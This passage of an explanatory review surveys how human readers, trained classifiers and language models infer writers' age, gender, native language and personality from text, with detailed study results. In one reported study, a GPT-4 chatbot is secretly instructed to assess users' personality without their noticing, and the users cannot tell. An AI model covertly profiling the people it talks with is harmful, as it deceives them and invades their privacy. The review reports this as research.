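Both crowds underestimated the ages of older users. In the Dutch game, the underestimates began with users in their late twenties and grew with age. Players tended to guess too high for the youngest users. Nguyen and colleagues point to research showing that people between about 30 and 55 use the most standard language, because they are under the most pressure at work to conform. A 38-year-old and a 50-year-old may therefore write very similarly.

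The Dutch players guessed too close to the middle of the age range, making older people seem younger and younger people seem older. Some shift toward the middle makes sense when the evidence is weak, but theirs was too large. Their average guess had a correlation of .87 with real age, and the error (guessed age minus real age) had a correlation of -.87 with real age. These figures imply that the average guess rose by only about five years for every ten years of real age. Well-calibrated guesses that were equally correlated with real age would have risen by about seven and a half.

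Someone who knew the real ages of some users could correct this by stretching the guesses away from the middle, but adding more players would not have fixed it. Players didn't improve during the game, even though they saw the right answer after every guess. The average session lasted fewer than three guesses, so they had little time to learn.

### People who do not write as expected

One user in the Dutch game was a 16-year-old boy who tweeted hearts and "loveyou". Of the 181 players who judged him, 77% thought he was female. He mostly talked with female friends on Twitter, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest he may have adapted his style to theirs. Another user was a 40-year-old woman who joked about the fall of the Dutch cabinet, and only 46% of 200 players recognised her as a woman.

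For people like these, guesses from style are less accurate than a coin toss, and a second reader is likely to make the same mistake. The overall accuracy of 84% doesn't show whether a particular person is one of them. Language models can make similar mistakes about age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), a case study of three texts, found that the least accurate of six models attributed a 17-year-old's formal exam answer to an adult in 90% of trials.

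Many sociolinguists object to treating such people as noise. They see gender as something people express through language differently depending on the setting and audience. *Where is the gender in gendered language?* (2001) describes an experiment in which people exchanged e-mails with two "netpals", both played by an experimenter. One netpal wrote in a style more typical of women and the other in a style more typical of men. Participants matched whichever style they received, and their own gender did not predict the language of their replies.

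Audience seems to matter outside the laboratory too. In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012) studied 14,464 American Twitter users, whose gender they inferred from first names. They used a program to rank the women by how typically female their language was. Among the people each woman regularly exchanged messages with, an average of 77% were women for the most typical tenth, compared with 40% for the least typical tenth.

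They also found more than one way of writing "like a woman". Women overall used slightly fewer standard dictionary words than men, but one cluster of similar writers, 90% of them women, used more than men did.

The objection does not rule out guessing gender from text, because an average difference can support a prediction regardless of its cause. Bamman and colleagues' own program identified users' gender with 88% accuracy from word counts alone. They accept that a simple division into male and female may be adequate for prediction, but argue that it misrepresents how gender and language are related.

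The cause of a gender difference in language matters when the setting changes. Bamman and colleagues describe a study in which Susan Herring and John Paolillo found the usual differences between men's and women's language in blogs, but the differences disappeared when they compared blogs of the same kind. Women wrote more diaries, and men wrote more blogs that linked to other sites. Suppose that women write 70% of the diaries and 30% of an equal number of link blogs. A reader who guesses "woman" for every blog in a diary style and "man" for the rest will be right about 70% of the time. But among diaries alone, that style doesn't help the reader tell women from men. In an e-mail exchange where people copy each other's style, a reader may learn more about the correspondent's style than about the writer's gender.

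## Programs that profile authors by their word use

Human readers often know which words go with a trait, but give those words too much weight. A program can learn the weights from data by comparing thousands of texts from people who have stated their age or gender or filled in a personality questionnaire. Researchers have built such programs since the early 2000s, using methods from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. The best of them guess gender more accurately than a single human reader, and the personality scores they assign usually correlate with questionnaire scores at about .3 to .4.

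But these programs learn whatever separates the groups in their training texts, which may be topic or genre rather than the trait itself, as with the diaries and link blogs.

### From labelled texts to a guess

Researchers first collect texts and label each one with its author's trait. The program then turns each text into a list of numbers, usually the frequency of each feature, such as a word or character sequence, relative to the text's length. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "she", serve a grammatical purpose and appear in texts on any subject. Character sequences are short strings, such as "ing" or "n't", that reflect spelling, word endings and punctuation. Topic words, such as "school" or "software", depend on the subject, which the writer may not have chosen.

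Next, the program fits a classifier, which gives each feature a weight. To classify a text, it multiplies each frequency by its weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni, 2002) describes one way to find the weights. The program starts with neutral weights and goes through the training texts one at a time. Whenever it misclassifies a text, it moves the weights in the direction that would have corrected the mistake, with the largest changes for the features most prominent in that text. It repeats this until it classifies every training text correctly or stops improving.

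Finally, the researchers test the classifier on texts that they did not use to train it. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the collection into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The test texts should come from authors whose writing is not in the training texts. Otherwise, the program may score well by recognising individual authors' habits.

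### Adding up weak cues

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a cue. It is the number of times more common the cue is among writers with the trait than among writers without it. As an invented example, suppose that half the members of an online forum are over 40. An anonymous post contains an ellipsis between sentences (ratio 1.3), double spaces after full stops (1.5) and an emoji (0.8, because emoji are slightly rarer among the over-40s). If the cues are independent, the ratios multiply:

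1 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.56

The odds have moved from even to 1.56 to 1, so the probability that the writer is over 40 is 1.56/2.56, or 61%.

Three weak cues add 11 percentage points, and a program with enough cues could be nearly certain if the cues were independent. Twenty independent cues with a ratio of 1.2 each would give odds of 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of about 97%.

Twenty weak cues rarely add up to a confident guess, partly because they seldom all point the same way. Suppose that each cue appears in 6 out of 11 posts by people over 40 and 5 out of 11 posts by younger people. The presence of a cue then multiplies the odds that the writer is over 40 by 1.2, and its absence divides them by 1.2. A typical post by someone over 40 has about eleven of the cues and lacks nine. The nine missing cues cancel nine of those present, and the remaining two give a 59% probability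 that the writer is over 40. Fewer than one such post in 100,000 has all twenty cues. A program that combined the cues perfectly would classify about 66% of writers correctly.

Real cues also overlap. Someone who writes about a daughter is likely to use "she", "her", "school" and "birthday" as well, and these words are mostly one piece of evidence counted several times. If n bell-shaped cues each have a ratio of L, and any two of them correlate at ρ among writers of the same group, the right combined ratio is

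L^( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

The divisor also appears in the formula for panels of judges, because overlapping cues share errors as like-minded judges do. With a correlation of .2, twenty cues are worth about four independent ones. If all twenty point the same way, they give a probability of 68%, compared with 97% if they were independent. Adding more cues of the same kind cannot raise it above 71%. A program can do better only by finding cues that overlap less, or by reading more text so that each count is more reliable.

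Ignoring the overlap between cues can make a program less accurate. In an experiment by Koppel and colleagues, a method called naive Bayes, which multiplies ratios as though all cues were independent, correctly identified the author's gender for 64% of fiction texts and 61% of non-fiction texts. With the same features, their own method, which accounts for how cues combine, was correct for 79.5% and 82.6%.

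### The classic studies

For that experiment, Koppel and colleagues used 566 documents from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, with equal numbers by men and women in each genre. They left out topic words and counted 405 function words, parts of speech, and short sequences of parts of speech, such as a preposition followed by an article and a noun. When they trained the program on all the documents together, it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training it separately on fiction and non-fiction produced the two higher figures above.

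With only eight features for each gender, the program still identified the author's gender correctly for 76.8% of the fiction and 79.1% of the non-fiction. In fiction, women used "she" 139 times per 10,000 words and men 67 times, while women used "the" 418 times and men 520. But the documents averaged 34,320 words, about the length of a novella, and word frequencies are much less stable in a short post.

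In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues (2009) extended the method to other traits. For gender and age, they used the complete blogs of 19,320 people, averaging 7,250 words each. For native language, they used English essays by 1,290 university students from five countries. For neuroticism, they used stream-of-consciousness essays by 198 psychology students. The table shows the percentage of authors the program classified correctly.

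| Trait | Baseline | Style features | Topic words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 answers) | 50.0 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 76.1 |
| Age (3 groups) | 42.7 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.7 |
| Native language (5 answers) | 20.0 | 65.1 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Neuroticism (high or low) | 50.0 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

(The style features are function words and parts of speech. The topic features are the 1,000 frequent words that best separated the groups, so they can include some function words too.)

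Some of these tasks were easier than they sound. The age groups were 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47, and the researchers left out everyone in between, so the program never had to distinguish a 22-year-old from a 23-year-old. For neuroticism, they compared only the top and bottom thirds of scorers. If the scores are bell-shaped, 65.7% accuracy on that task corresponds to a correlation of about .35, and to about 62% accuracy if they had split all the scorers in half. With only 198 essays, the 65.7% has a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points either way.

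The native-language result is the clearest example of how high accuracy can mislead. The words that best identified Spanish students included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle", the name of a family in a play by Oliver Goldsmith, presumably because some of them had to write about the play. Argamon and colleagues warn that differences in topic words in these essays are most likely artifacts of the assignments.

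Mistakes in English are better evidence because they can come from the writer's first language. For example, speakers of Romance languages may write "outhor" for "author". *Determining an author's native language by mining a text for errors* (2005), an earlier study from the same research group, used such errors along with other features of style. It identified the writer's native language correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 20% by chance among the five languages.

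### From the PAN competitions to GPT-4

Results from different collections of text are hard to compare, so researchers set up shared contests. PAN, a yearly series of competitions in digital text forensics, ran its first profiling task in 2013. Entrants in *Author Profiling 2013* (2013) had to get both an author's gender and one of three age groups right. The baseline accuracy was 16.5%, close to the one in six expected from guessing, and two of the ranked teams scored below it.

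The 2016 task was the first in which programs had to predict gender in a different genre from the one they had trained on. In PAN's *Author Profiling 2017* (2017), programs had to predict gender and language variety from Twitter feeds. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which reviews this work, reports a best accuracy of 80% to 85% for gender on English tweets when the training and test texts came from the same source.

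In the 2018 contest, the best program working from English text alone identified gender with 82.21% accuracy, and the top three were within 1.2 points of each other. It was trained on 100 tweets from each of 3,000 labelled Twitter users. In 2023, the researchers who ran the best-known test of language models on Reddit posts gave the same task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They gave it no labelled examples (a "zero-shot" test), only the tweets and a short request to guess whether the writer was male or female. GPT-4 was right about 1,715 of 1,900 users, or 90.3%, so its error rate was just over half that of the 2018 program.

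The comparison isn't exact because the official test set was unavailable, so the researchers sampled users from the contest's training data. Sampling error can't explain an eight-point gap with 1,900 users, but the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Some of the tweets may also have been in GPT-4's training data, though not necessarily with the contest's labels. Still, GPT-4 can't have got its result by learning quirks of the labelled collection, as a trained classifier could. It could also use statements that a word count handles badly, such as a joke that makes sense only if the writer has a husband.

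Trained classifiers still outperform language models on some tests. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compared trained classifiers with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, used zero-shot. The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine sensitivity and positive predictive value. On gender, the trained classifiers scored .694, Llama .494 and random guessing .495. On age group, the trained classifiers scored .351, Llama .121 and random guessing .244. Llama may have scored so far below chance on age group because it put nearly everyone in the same group. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 1,500 comments from each of two social media sites and found that its accuracy varied across three gender groups and between the sites.

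These failures don't contradict GPT-4's result, because the models and texts were different, and a hundred tweets give a model much more evidence than one comment. They show that a claim that a language model can infer gender needs to specify the model, the kind of text and the amount of text. All of these models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

PAN has moved away from age and gender. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) lists profiling datasets from 2020 to 2022 for detecting users who spread fake news, hate speech, or irony and stereotypes, which is closer to classifying behaviour than to inferring a personal trait. According to *SPARC* (2026), a paper on profiling speakers from transcripts, researchers now treat inferring personal traits as a privacy risk and test general-purpose language models on it.

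Researchers still use trained word-count models to measure traits. *I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) used one trained on the social media posts and blogs of more than 70,000 people. For people outside its training data, the model identified gender with 90% accuracy, and its age estimates correlated at .86 with stated age. A classifier trained on enough data can therefore match GPT-4's accuracy on gender, although the two were tested on different texts.

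### Trained programs and personality

Programs predict personality much less accurately than gender or age. The table compares two trained models with a meta-analysis. The Facebook model is the one that Kosinski, Stillwell and colleagues built, which learned from words and from automatically generated topics. The Reddit model comes from Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early neural language model that represents each word in its context, on comments by members of fiction-writing communities. The average comes from Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021), who combined 23 studies in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?*

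| Trait | Facebook model | Reddit model | Average of 23 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .39 | .30 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .37 | .27 |
| Extraversion | .42 | .26 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .35 | .35 | .26 |
| Neuroticism | .35 | .28 | .26 |

Even a program with the highest correlation in the table, .43, would put only about 64% of people in the correct half. The Reddit model is more sophisticated than the Facebook one, but its correlations are no higher. This is weak evidence about the methods, because the Reddit model was trained on fewer than 900 people and tested on about 220 others, and the small test sample leaves wide margins of error (.13 to .38 for extraversion).

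Both models did best on openness, which strangers reading short texts could barely judge. So the writing seems to contain evidence of openness that human readers miss, although the models had far more text from each person than most of the readers did.

Results in the meta-analysis vary far more than chance would produce, so the averages are a poor guide to how well a new program will do. Studies that trained a predictive model found average correlations of .42 to .58, depending on the trait, compared with .21 to .25 for studies that used simpler scores. But only four studies trained a model. For openness, three of them found correlations between .37 and .43, while the fourth, with 376 people, found .78. That is well above the .50 typical of people who know each other well, and it probably reflects something peculiar to the study, so the other three are a better guide.

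Papers from conferences also reported higher correlations (.37 to .50) than journal articles did (.22 to .25). Moreno and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, but they excluded most of their 84 candidate papers, chiefly because the papers didn't report usable correlations or hadn't measured all five traits by questionnaire. Text length made no detectable difference, but this comparison, like Ambady and Rosenthal's of thin slices, is between different studies.

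### Is it the person, or the topic and genre?

The main objection to all these results is that a program may have learned to recognize the topic or the kind of text instead of anything about the people writing. Researchers can check this by training a program in one setting and testing it in another.

Koppel and colleagues trained a program to infer a writer's gender from function words and parts of speech. When they trained it on fiction and tested it on non-fiction, or the other way round, its accuracy fell to barely above 50%. Researchers had chosen these features because they depend little on topic, but they depend heavily on genre, and the same features separated fiction from non-fiction with 98% accuracy.

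A program that learns to identify an author's gender in one genre can fail in another, even when the same gender difference exists in both. In fiction, for example, men used 732 pronouns per 10,000 words and women 809, while in non-fiction men used 291 and women 331. A program that learned from fiction to classify anyone above 770 as a woman would classify practically every non-fiction author as a man, and in a balanced sample it would be right about half the time. Women used more pronouns in both genres, but the threshold learned from fiction is too high for non-fiction. *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts*, by Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, also reports gender differences in both genres.

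The best test of topic's effect comes from research on identifying writers' native languages. Brooke and Hirst (2012), in *Robust, lexicalized native language identification*, trained classifiers to tell seven native languages apart (chance accuracy was 14.3% throughout), using a later version of the essay collection that Argamon and colleagues had used. They compared random splits of the essays with splits in which the training and test texts shared no topics, then tried the classifiers on two other collections.

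| Test texts | Function words only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection, topics mixed | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| Same collection, new topics | 46.7% | 81.6% |
| Online journal entries | 27.6% | 46.8% |
| English exam answers | 20.0% | 39.1% |

Separating the topics lowered the full classifier's accuracy by about nine points and the function-word classifier's by eleven, so leaving out topic words doesn't stop topic from affecting a program's accuracy. The full classifier lost more, around half its accuracy, on a different kind of writing.

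Brooke and Hirst also reversed the test, training on a much larger and more varied set of journal entries from a language-learning website. Accuracy was 61.6% on the essays and 50.8% on the exam answers. When they adjusted only the thresholds, using a small sample of the new texts and the known mix of languages, accuracy rose to 78.0% and 65.7%. Much of the loss therefore came from miscalibration, as the pronoun example suggests. The size of the training set didn't fully explain the results, since a smaller set of journal entries, about the size of the essay collection, still gave 59.1% on the exam answers.

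Some words carried over between the collections because learners prefer English phrases that resemble ones in their own language. For example, "decide to" comes more easily to French speakers than to Chinese speakers because French has a similar construction and Chinese doesn't.

Bykh and Meurers (2012), in *Native Language Identification Using Recurring N-grams*, challenged the claim that topic explains the results on the essays. They reached 89.7% accuracy on seven languages within the collection, and their classifiers remained accurate on three independently compiled collections with other topics. The two teams' results across collections are hard to reconcile completely, because accuracy depends on which languages and texts a test includes. Both sets of results support the view that first languages leave traces that survive a change of topic, but the teams disagree about how much of a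 score on a single collection comes from those traces.

The evidence casts more doubt on the early results for gender. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, describes a study that reanalyzed the blogs Argamon and colleagues had used. When the study controlled for the bloggers' occupations, features that had predicted gender no longer did. If more of the men in the collection worked in technology, a program could have scored well partly by detecting who worked in technology. However, the survey also reports that gender classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another usually do better than chance, although they are less accurate. *Bleaching Text* (2018) replaced the words in tweets with abstract features to remove most of the information about topic. These features still predicted gender surprisingly well, even across languages.

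Genre affects individual style too. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes an experiment in which the same people wrote on several topics in several genres. A program identified the writers correctly 94% of the time on a new topic and 82% of the time in a new genre.

Personality cues also change with the setting. Spitzley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions*, recorded 340 people playing hour-long games in groups of five to eight, and found fewer links between language and personality than earlier studies had. Someone playing in a group has less control over the subject, and less room to talk about themselves, than someone writing a diary. This is a reason to be cautious about applying a model to texts unlike those it was trained on. Giorgi and colleagues, for example, used the Facebook personality model on reviews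 of Chicago hotels, but its published correlations come from Facebook users and may not hold for such reviews.

How much the objection matters depends on how the program will be used. When a teacher assigns the topic, as with the Spanish students and their comedy, topic words reflect the assignment and will mislead anyone who applies the program to other writing. When people choose their own topics, the choice is evidence about them. A program that guesses a blogger is a teenager because she writes about homework captures little about how teenagers use language. It will often be right about other bloggers, though it could easily mistake a teacher who writes about homework for a teenager.

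## Language models estimating personality

The programs in the previous section had to learn from hundreds or thousands of labelled writers before they could score anyone's personality, but a general-purpose language model needs only a text and a short request. When people wrote the text for a purpose other than assessing personality, the model's scores usually correlate with questionnaire results at between .1 and .3. When a chatbot asks questions meant to bring out personality, the correlation rises to about .45, close to the .50 typical of people who know each other well.

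### Facebook posts

Later studies usually cite *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) as the benchmark. The researchers used data from 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire through a Facebook app. They gave each person's latest 200 status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 20 at a time, with a short prompt to rate each trait from 1 to 5 and no worked examples. They then averaged the ratings.

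The models' personality estimates had an average correlation of .29 with self-reports, ranging from .22 (GPT-3.5 on conscientiousness) to .33 (GPT-4 on openness). GPT-4 averaged slightly higher than GPT-3.5 (.31 against .27), but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any single trait. With no training on the task, the models reached about three-quarters of the .38 average of the trained Facebook model in the previous section.

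Newer models did no better on Italian posts. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook activity from 1,214 users. Even with both models and both years combined, the correlations ranged only from .13 for neuroticism to .23 for extraversion. The abstract's figures are higher, at .18 to .31, because the researchers corrected for random error in their ten-item questionnaire. They also removed the effects of sex and age, which Peters and Matz did not do in their main results, and their users posted less than Peters and Matz's.

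### When "near chance" and "moderate" mean the same thing

Other researchers have concluded that language models can hardly judge personality. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people’s personality*, tested three models on about 2,400 stream-of-consciousness essays by students. The labels divided the students at the median of each trait, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was between 51% and 58%, depending on the model and prompt, which they call close to random guessing. Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *PsyTEx*, got 52% to 57% on the same essays.

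These results are closer to those of Peters and Matz than they sound. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .29 puts 59% of people in the correct half, and 58% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about .25. With 2,400 essays, the margin of error is two percentage points, so the best of these results are clearly better than guessing. According to a summary by Di Cursi and colleagues, the best correlations in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025), which used these essays and a set of tweets, were .25 to .29.

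Popa and colleagues also tested 250 users of the same Facebook app that Peters and Matz drew on, but found much weaker correlations, mostly below .1. With 250 people, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The amount of text is also an unlikely explanation, since these users had about 40 updates each, and Peters and Matz got much of their accuracy from the first 20. The prompts differed, and Peters and Matz averaged three rounds of ratings, but it isn't clear that either difference would have such a large effect.

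*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic results. In each of 135 experiments, one of five models judged whether a trait was present or absent in a text. The texts were the student essays, Facebook updates, and Reddit posts with a median length of 25 words. Only 13 experiments met the researchers' standard of an F1 score of at least .5 for both answers, which a coin toss would roughly achieve when half the people have the trait.

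A model can fail this test even if it ranks people fairly well. Suppose its ratings correlate at .3 with the trait, but it answers "present" for 90% of people. It will be right about 54% of the time, instead of the 60% it would reach by answering "present" for half of them, and its F1 score for people without the trait will be about .24. The prompts made lopsided answers more likely. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer 1 for "high or moderate levels" of a trait, but the essays' labels split people at the median. If GPT-4 followed its instructions, it would be marked wrong on a moderately open student just below the median. In the basic prompt for the four smaller models, the researchers told them to judge the content of the text and not the person, but scored their answers against labels for the person.

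### Asking the right questions

A chatbot can steer the conversation, whereas status updates and class essays contain whatever their writers happened to mention. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters, Cerf and Matz had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then complete a 60-item questionnaire. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about.

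The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with one of three hidden instructions. The first was to work out the person's Big Five traits without the person noticing. The second was to get to know the person as if meeting them for the first time. The third was only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then read each transcript and rated the person.

The average correlation with self-reports was .44 for the assessor, .22 for the chatbot getting to know people and .12 for the assistant. Since everyone sent the same number of messages, the difference must come mainly from what the chatbot got people to talk about. Telling participants to chat naturally rather than to use the chatbot however they liked made no significant difference.

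Participants found the assessor about as natural and pleasant as the chatbot that was only getting to know them, and they found both more humanlike than the assistant. People are therefore unlikely to notice from how a conversation feels that a chatbot is assessing them. Ordinary requests for help revealed much less about personality, although 15 messages is far fewer than a regular user sends in a year.

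In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 questions, four for each trait, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to explore each one with participants in a short conversation. One question about extraversion was whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Correlations between the model's estimates and scores on a 50-item questionnaire ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. These figures are rough because the study had only 33 participants. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness is about .04 to .64.

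Some of those questions are close to questionnaire items, so the agreement partly reflects people answering similar questions twice. Participants also rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence that the chatbot is accurate, because they were equal even for agreeableness and extraversion, on which the two methods gave significantly different scores.

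The next table converts the average correlations into the share of people whom the scores would put in the correct half.

| Study | What the model read | Average correlation | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with an ordinary assistant | .12 | 54% |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook activity | .17 | 56% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a bot getting acquainted | .22 | 57% |
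| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates | .29 | 59% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a covert assessor | .44 | 65% |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided conversations | .46 | 65% |

A long interview isn't enough for language models to estimate personality accurately if the questions are about something else. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, used recorded interviews with 555 American adults, of whom 518 had usable scores on a ten-item personality questionnaire. Interviewers asked about the previous day, stressful experiences and how people coped with them. The interviews averaged almost 3,000 words, but the highest correlation between any of the four models' estimates and the questionnaire scores was .25, for GPT-4.1 mini on conscientiousness.

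The researchers had made the task harder by stripping punctuation and common words from the transcripts. The standard list of such words includes "I" and "not", so a model may have read "nervous" where someone had said they were not nervous. But this can't fully explain the weak scores, because GPT-5 mini's scores were still weak and inconsistent when much the same team later gave it the transcripts as conversations, with the interviewers' questions left in.

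More text helps only up to a point. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave a model the first 100 words, the first 1,000 words or the whole interview in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, an earlier version of the interview study. With 100 words, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000, they reached about .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, and the full interview was no better. Peters and Matz likewise found that accuracy grew from 20 updates to 200, but most of the final accuracy came well before 200.

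### Fine-tuning, and newer models

Researchers can also fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on text from people whose personality scores they know. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the other 20%, about 104 people. In the better of two training runs, its estimates correlated with self-reports at .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness. An earlier version of the paper, which tested other methods, reported no correlation above .26.

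A correlation of .72 is well above what friends and spouses achieve, but there is reason to doubt that the model achieved it by inferring personality. The interviews came from five separate studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. A firefighter's interview is easy to tell from a student's, so if average scores differed between the groups, a fine-tuned model could do well by recognising the group and predicting that group's typical score for everyone in it. A model given only a prompt could not do this, because it had never seen the groups' scores.

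Group membership alone could produce a correlation of .7 only if differences between the groups accounted for about half the variation in scores. That would be surprising if the differences were real, but less so if the five studies had recorded answers differently. The average scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were oddly low, at 2.74 and 2.63 on a scale of 1 to 5, since people tend to rate themselves above the midpoint on both. Calculating the correlations within each group would show how much the model had learned about individuals.

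Fine-tuning probably helps, even if not by this much. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several ways of scoring people's answers to open-ended questions. Scores from fine-tuned models agreed most closely with self-reports, and scores from models given only a prompt agreed least.

GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, is the newest model named in any of these studies. The frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable and might infer more from the same text, but moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the average correlation by only .04. Better models may improve estimates more by asking better questions than by getting more out of existing text.

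### Models that agree with each other

In the study of Italian Facebook users, the two models agreed with each other much more than with the users, so agreement between models does not show that their description of someone is accurate.

| Trait | Agreement between the two models | Combined score, one year against the next | Combined score against self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .83 | .57 | .23 |
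| Openness | .79 | .60 | .20 |
| Agreeableness | .76 | .51 | .14 |
| Conscientiousness | .64 | .44 | .17 |
| Neuroticism | .58 | .46 | .13 |

Both models read the same posts, so they can be wrong in the same way. Someone who posts mainly on good nights out will seem outgoing to any reader, even if they would describe themselves as shy. For nearly every trait, two models' scores from the same year's posts agreed more closely than one model's scores from different years' posts. The scores therefore depended heavily on what a person happened to post that year.

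Averaging two models' ratings adds little accuracy when the models agree closely. On extraversion, each model alone correlated at about .215 with self-reports, and the models' agreement with each other was .83. The formula for panels of judges predicts that averaging the two should raise the correlation with self-reports to about .22, and the observed figure was .23. Averaging an unlimited number of models that agreed this closely would raise it only to about .24. The result would be a very precise estimate of how outgoing a person's posts look, but still a weak predictor of how outgoing they say they are.

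The interviews gave a similar result. The models' trait scores agreed with each other at .54 to .76, and GPT-4.1 mini gave almost the same scores when it repeated the task, but no correlation with self-reports reached .3.

An experiment by Bhandarkar and colleagues suggests that models, like human readers, rely on cues with little validity. They asked each model to mark the passages in the student essays that were relevant to a trait, deleted those passages, and had the model judge the trait from what was left. They emphasise that accuracy changed little, but GPT-4o's judgments changed a great deal. On openness, it correctly classified 89% of the more open students and 20% of the less open ones from the full essays, compared with 46% and 75% without the marked passages. It had clearly used those passages to classify students as open, yet its overall accuracy rose slightly without them, from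 55% to 60%.

### Models and human readers

A fair comparison between models and people needs both to read the same texts. The .29 from Facebook posts is not directly comparable to the averages for strangers in Tskhay and Rule's meta-analysis, because the strangers read writing by different people in different settings.

In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with human readers in Czech. They asked 155 people to write four letters of about 200 words each: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rated every letter on the same scales as two human readers, a 65-year-old woman and a 35-year-old man without psychology degrees. Each writer also filled in a 44-item questionnaire about themselves, and someone close to them (the "partner") filled it in about the writer.

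The table shows the typical size of the errors (the root mean square error) for the prompt that worked best for ChatGPT on this measure. The last column, which isn't from the paper, shows the error from giving everyone the average self-rating. This error equals the standard deviation of the self-ratings.

| Trait | ChatGPT | Reader A | Reader B | Partner | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
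| Extraversion | 1.26 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

(Conscientiousness and openness have smaller errors partly because their scale ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 4.)

ChatGPT had smaller errors than both readers on every trait except conscientiousness, and smaller errors than the partners on agreeableness. But giving everyone the average score, without reading the letters, would have produced smaller errors than ChatGPT and both readers on all five traits, and smaller errors than the partners on four. Raters can achieve small errors by staying close to the average, and ChatGPT's ratings varied less than Reader A's on most traits. Its ratings also leaned towards flattering answers.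 With this prompt, it recognised 84% of the letters by highly agreeable people but only 5% of the letters by disagreeable ones.

The level of ChatGPT's ratings also depended on how the prompt was written. ChatGPT rated 5% of the letters by highly open writers as highly open when the instruction came before the letter, and 64% when it came after.

ChatGPT and both readers did less well on correlations, which ignore such shifts. ChatGPT did about as well as Reader A and better than Reader B, but most of the correlations were low or not statistically significant. ChatGPT's correlations exceeded .2 only for extraversion in the apologies, agreeableness in the complaints and conscientiousness in the holiday letters. Since the researchers tried every combination of trait, letter and prompt, a few of these may be due to chance. Overall, an early ChatGPT and two ordinary readers seem to have been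 about equally bad at judging personality from a single short letter.

In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's personalities from video diaries or from recordings of whatever was on their minds. They report that agreement between the models' scores and self-reports matched or exceeded established benchmarks, including how well people's self-ratings agree with other people's ratings of them. Averaging the models' scores gave the best agreement.

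The researchers in this study did not test the models against friends or family, so the comparison relies on figures from other studies, of other people. *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan's press release about the study, acknowledges this but opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close friends and family do. The results are still among the strongest for models without fine-tuning, and they fit the evidence from human judges that private thoughts reveal more than posts do.

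### Whether the questionnaire is at fault

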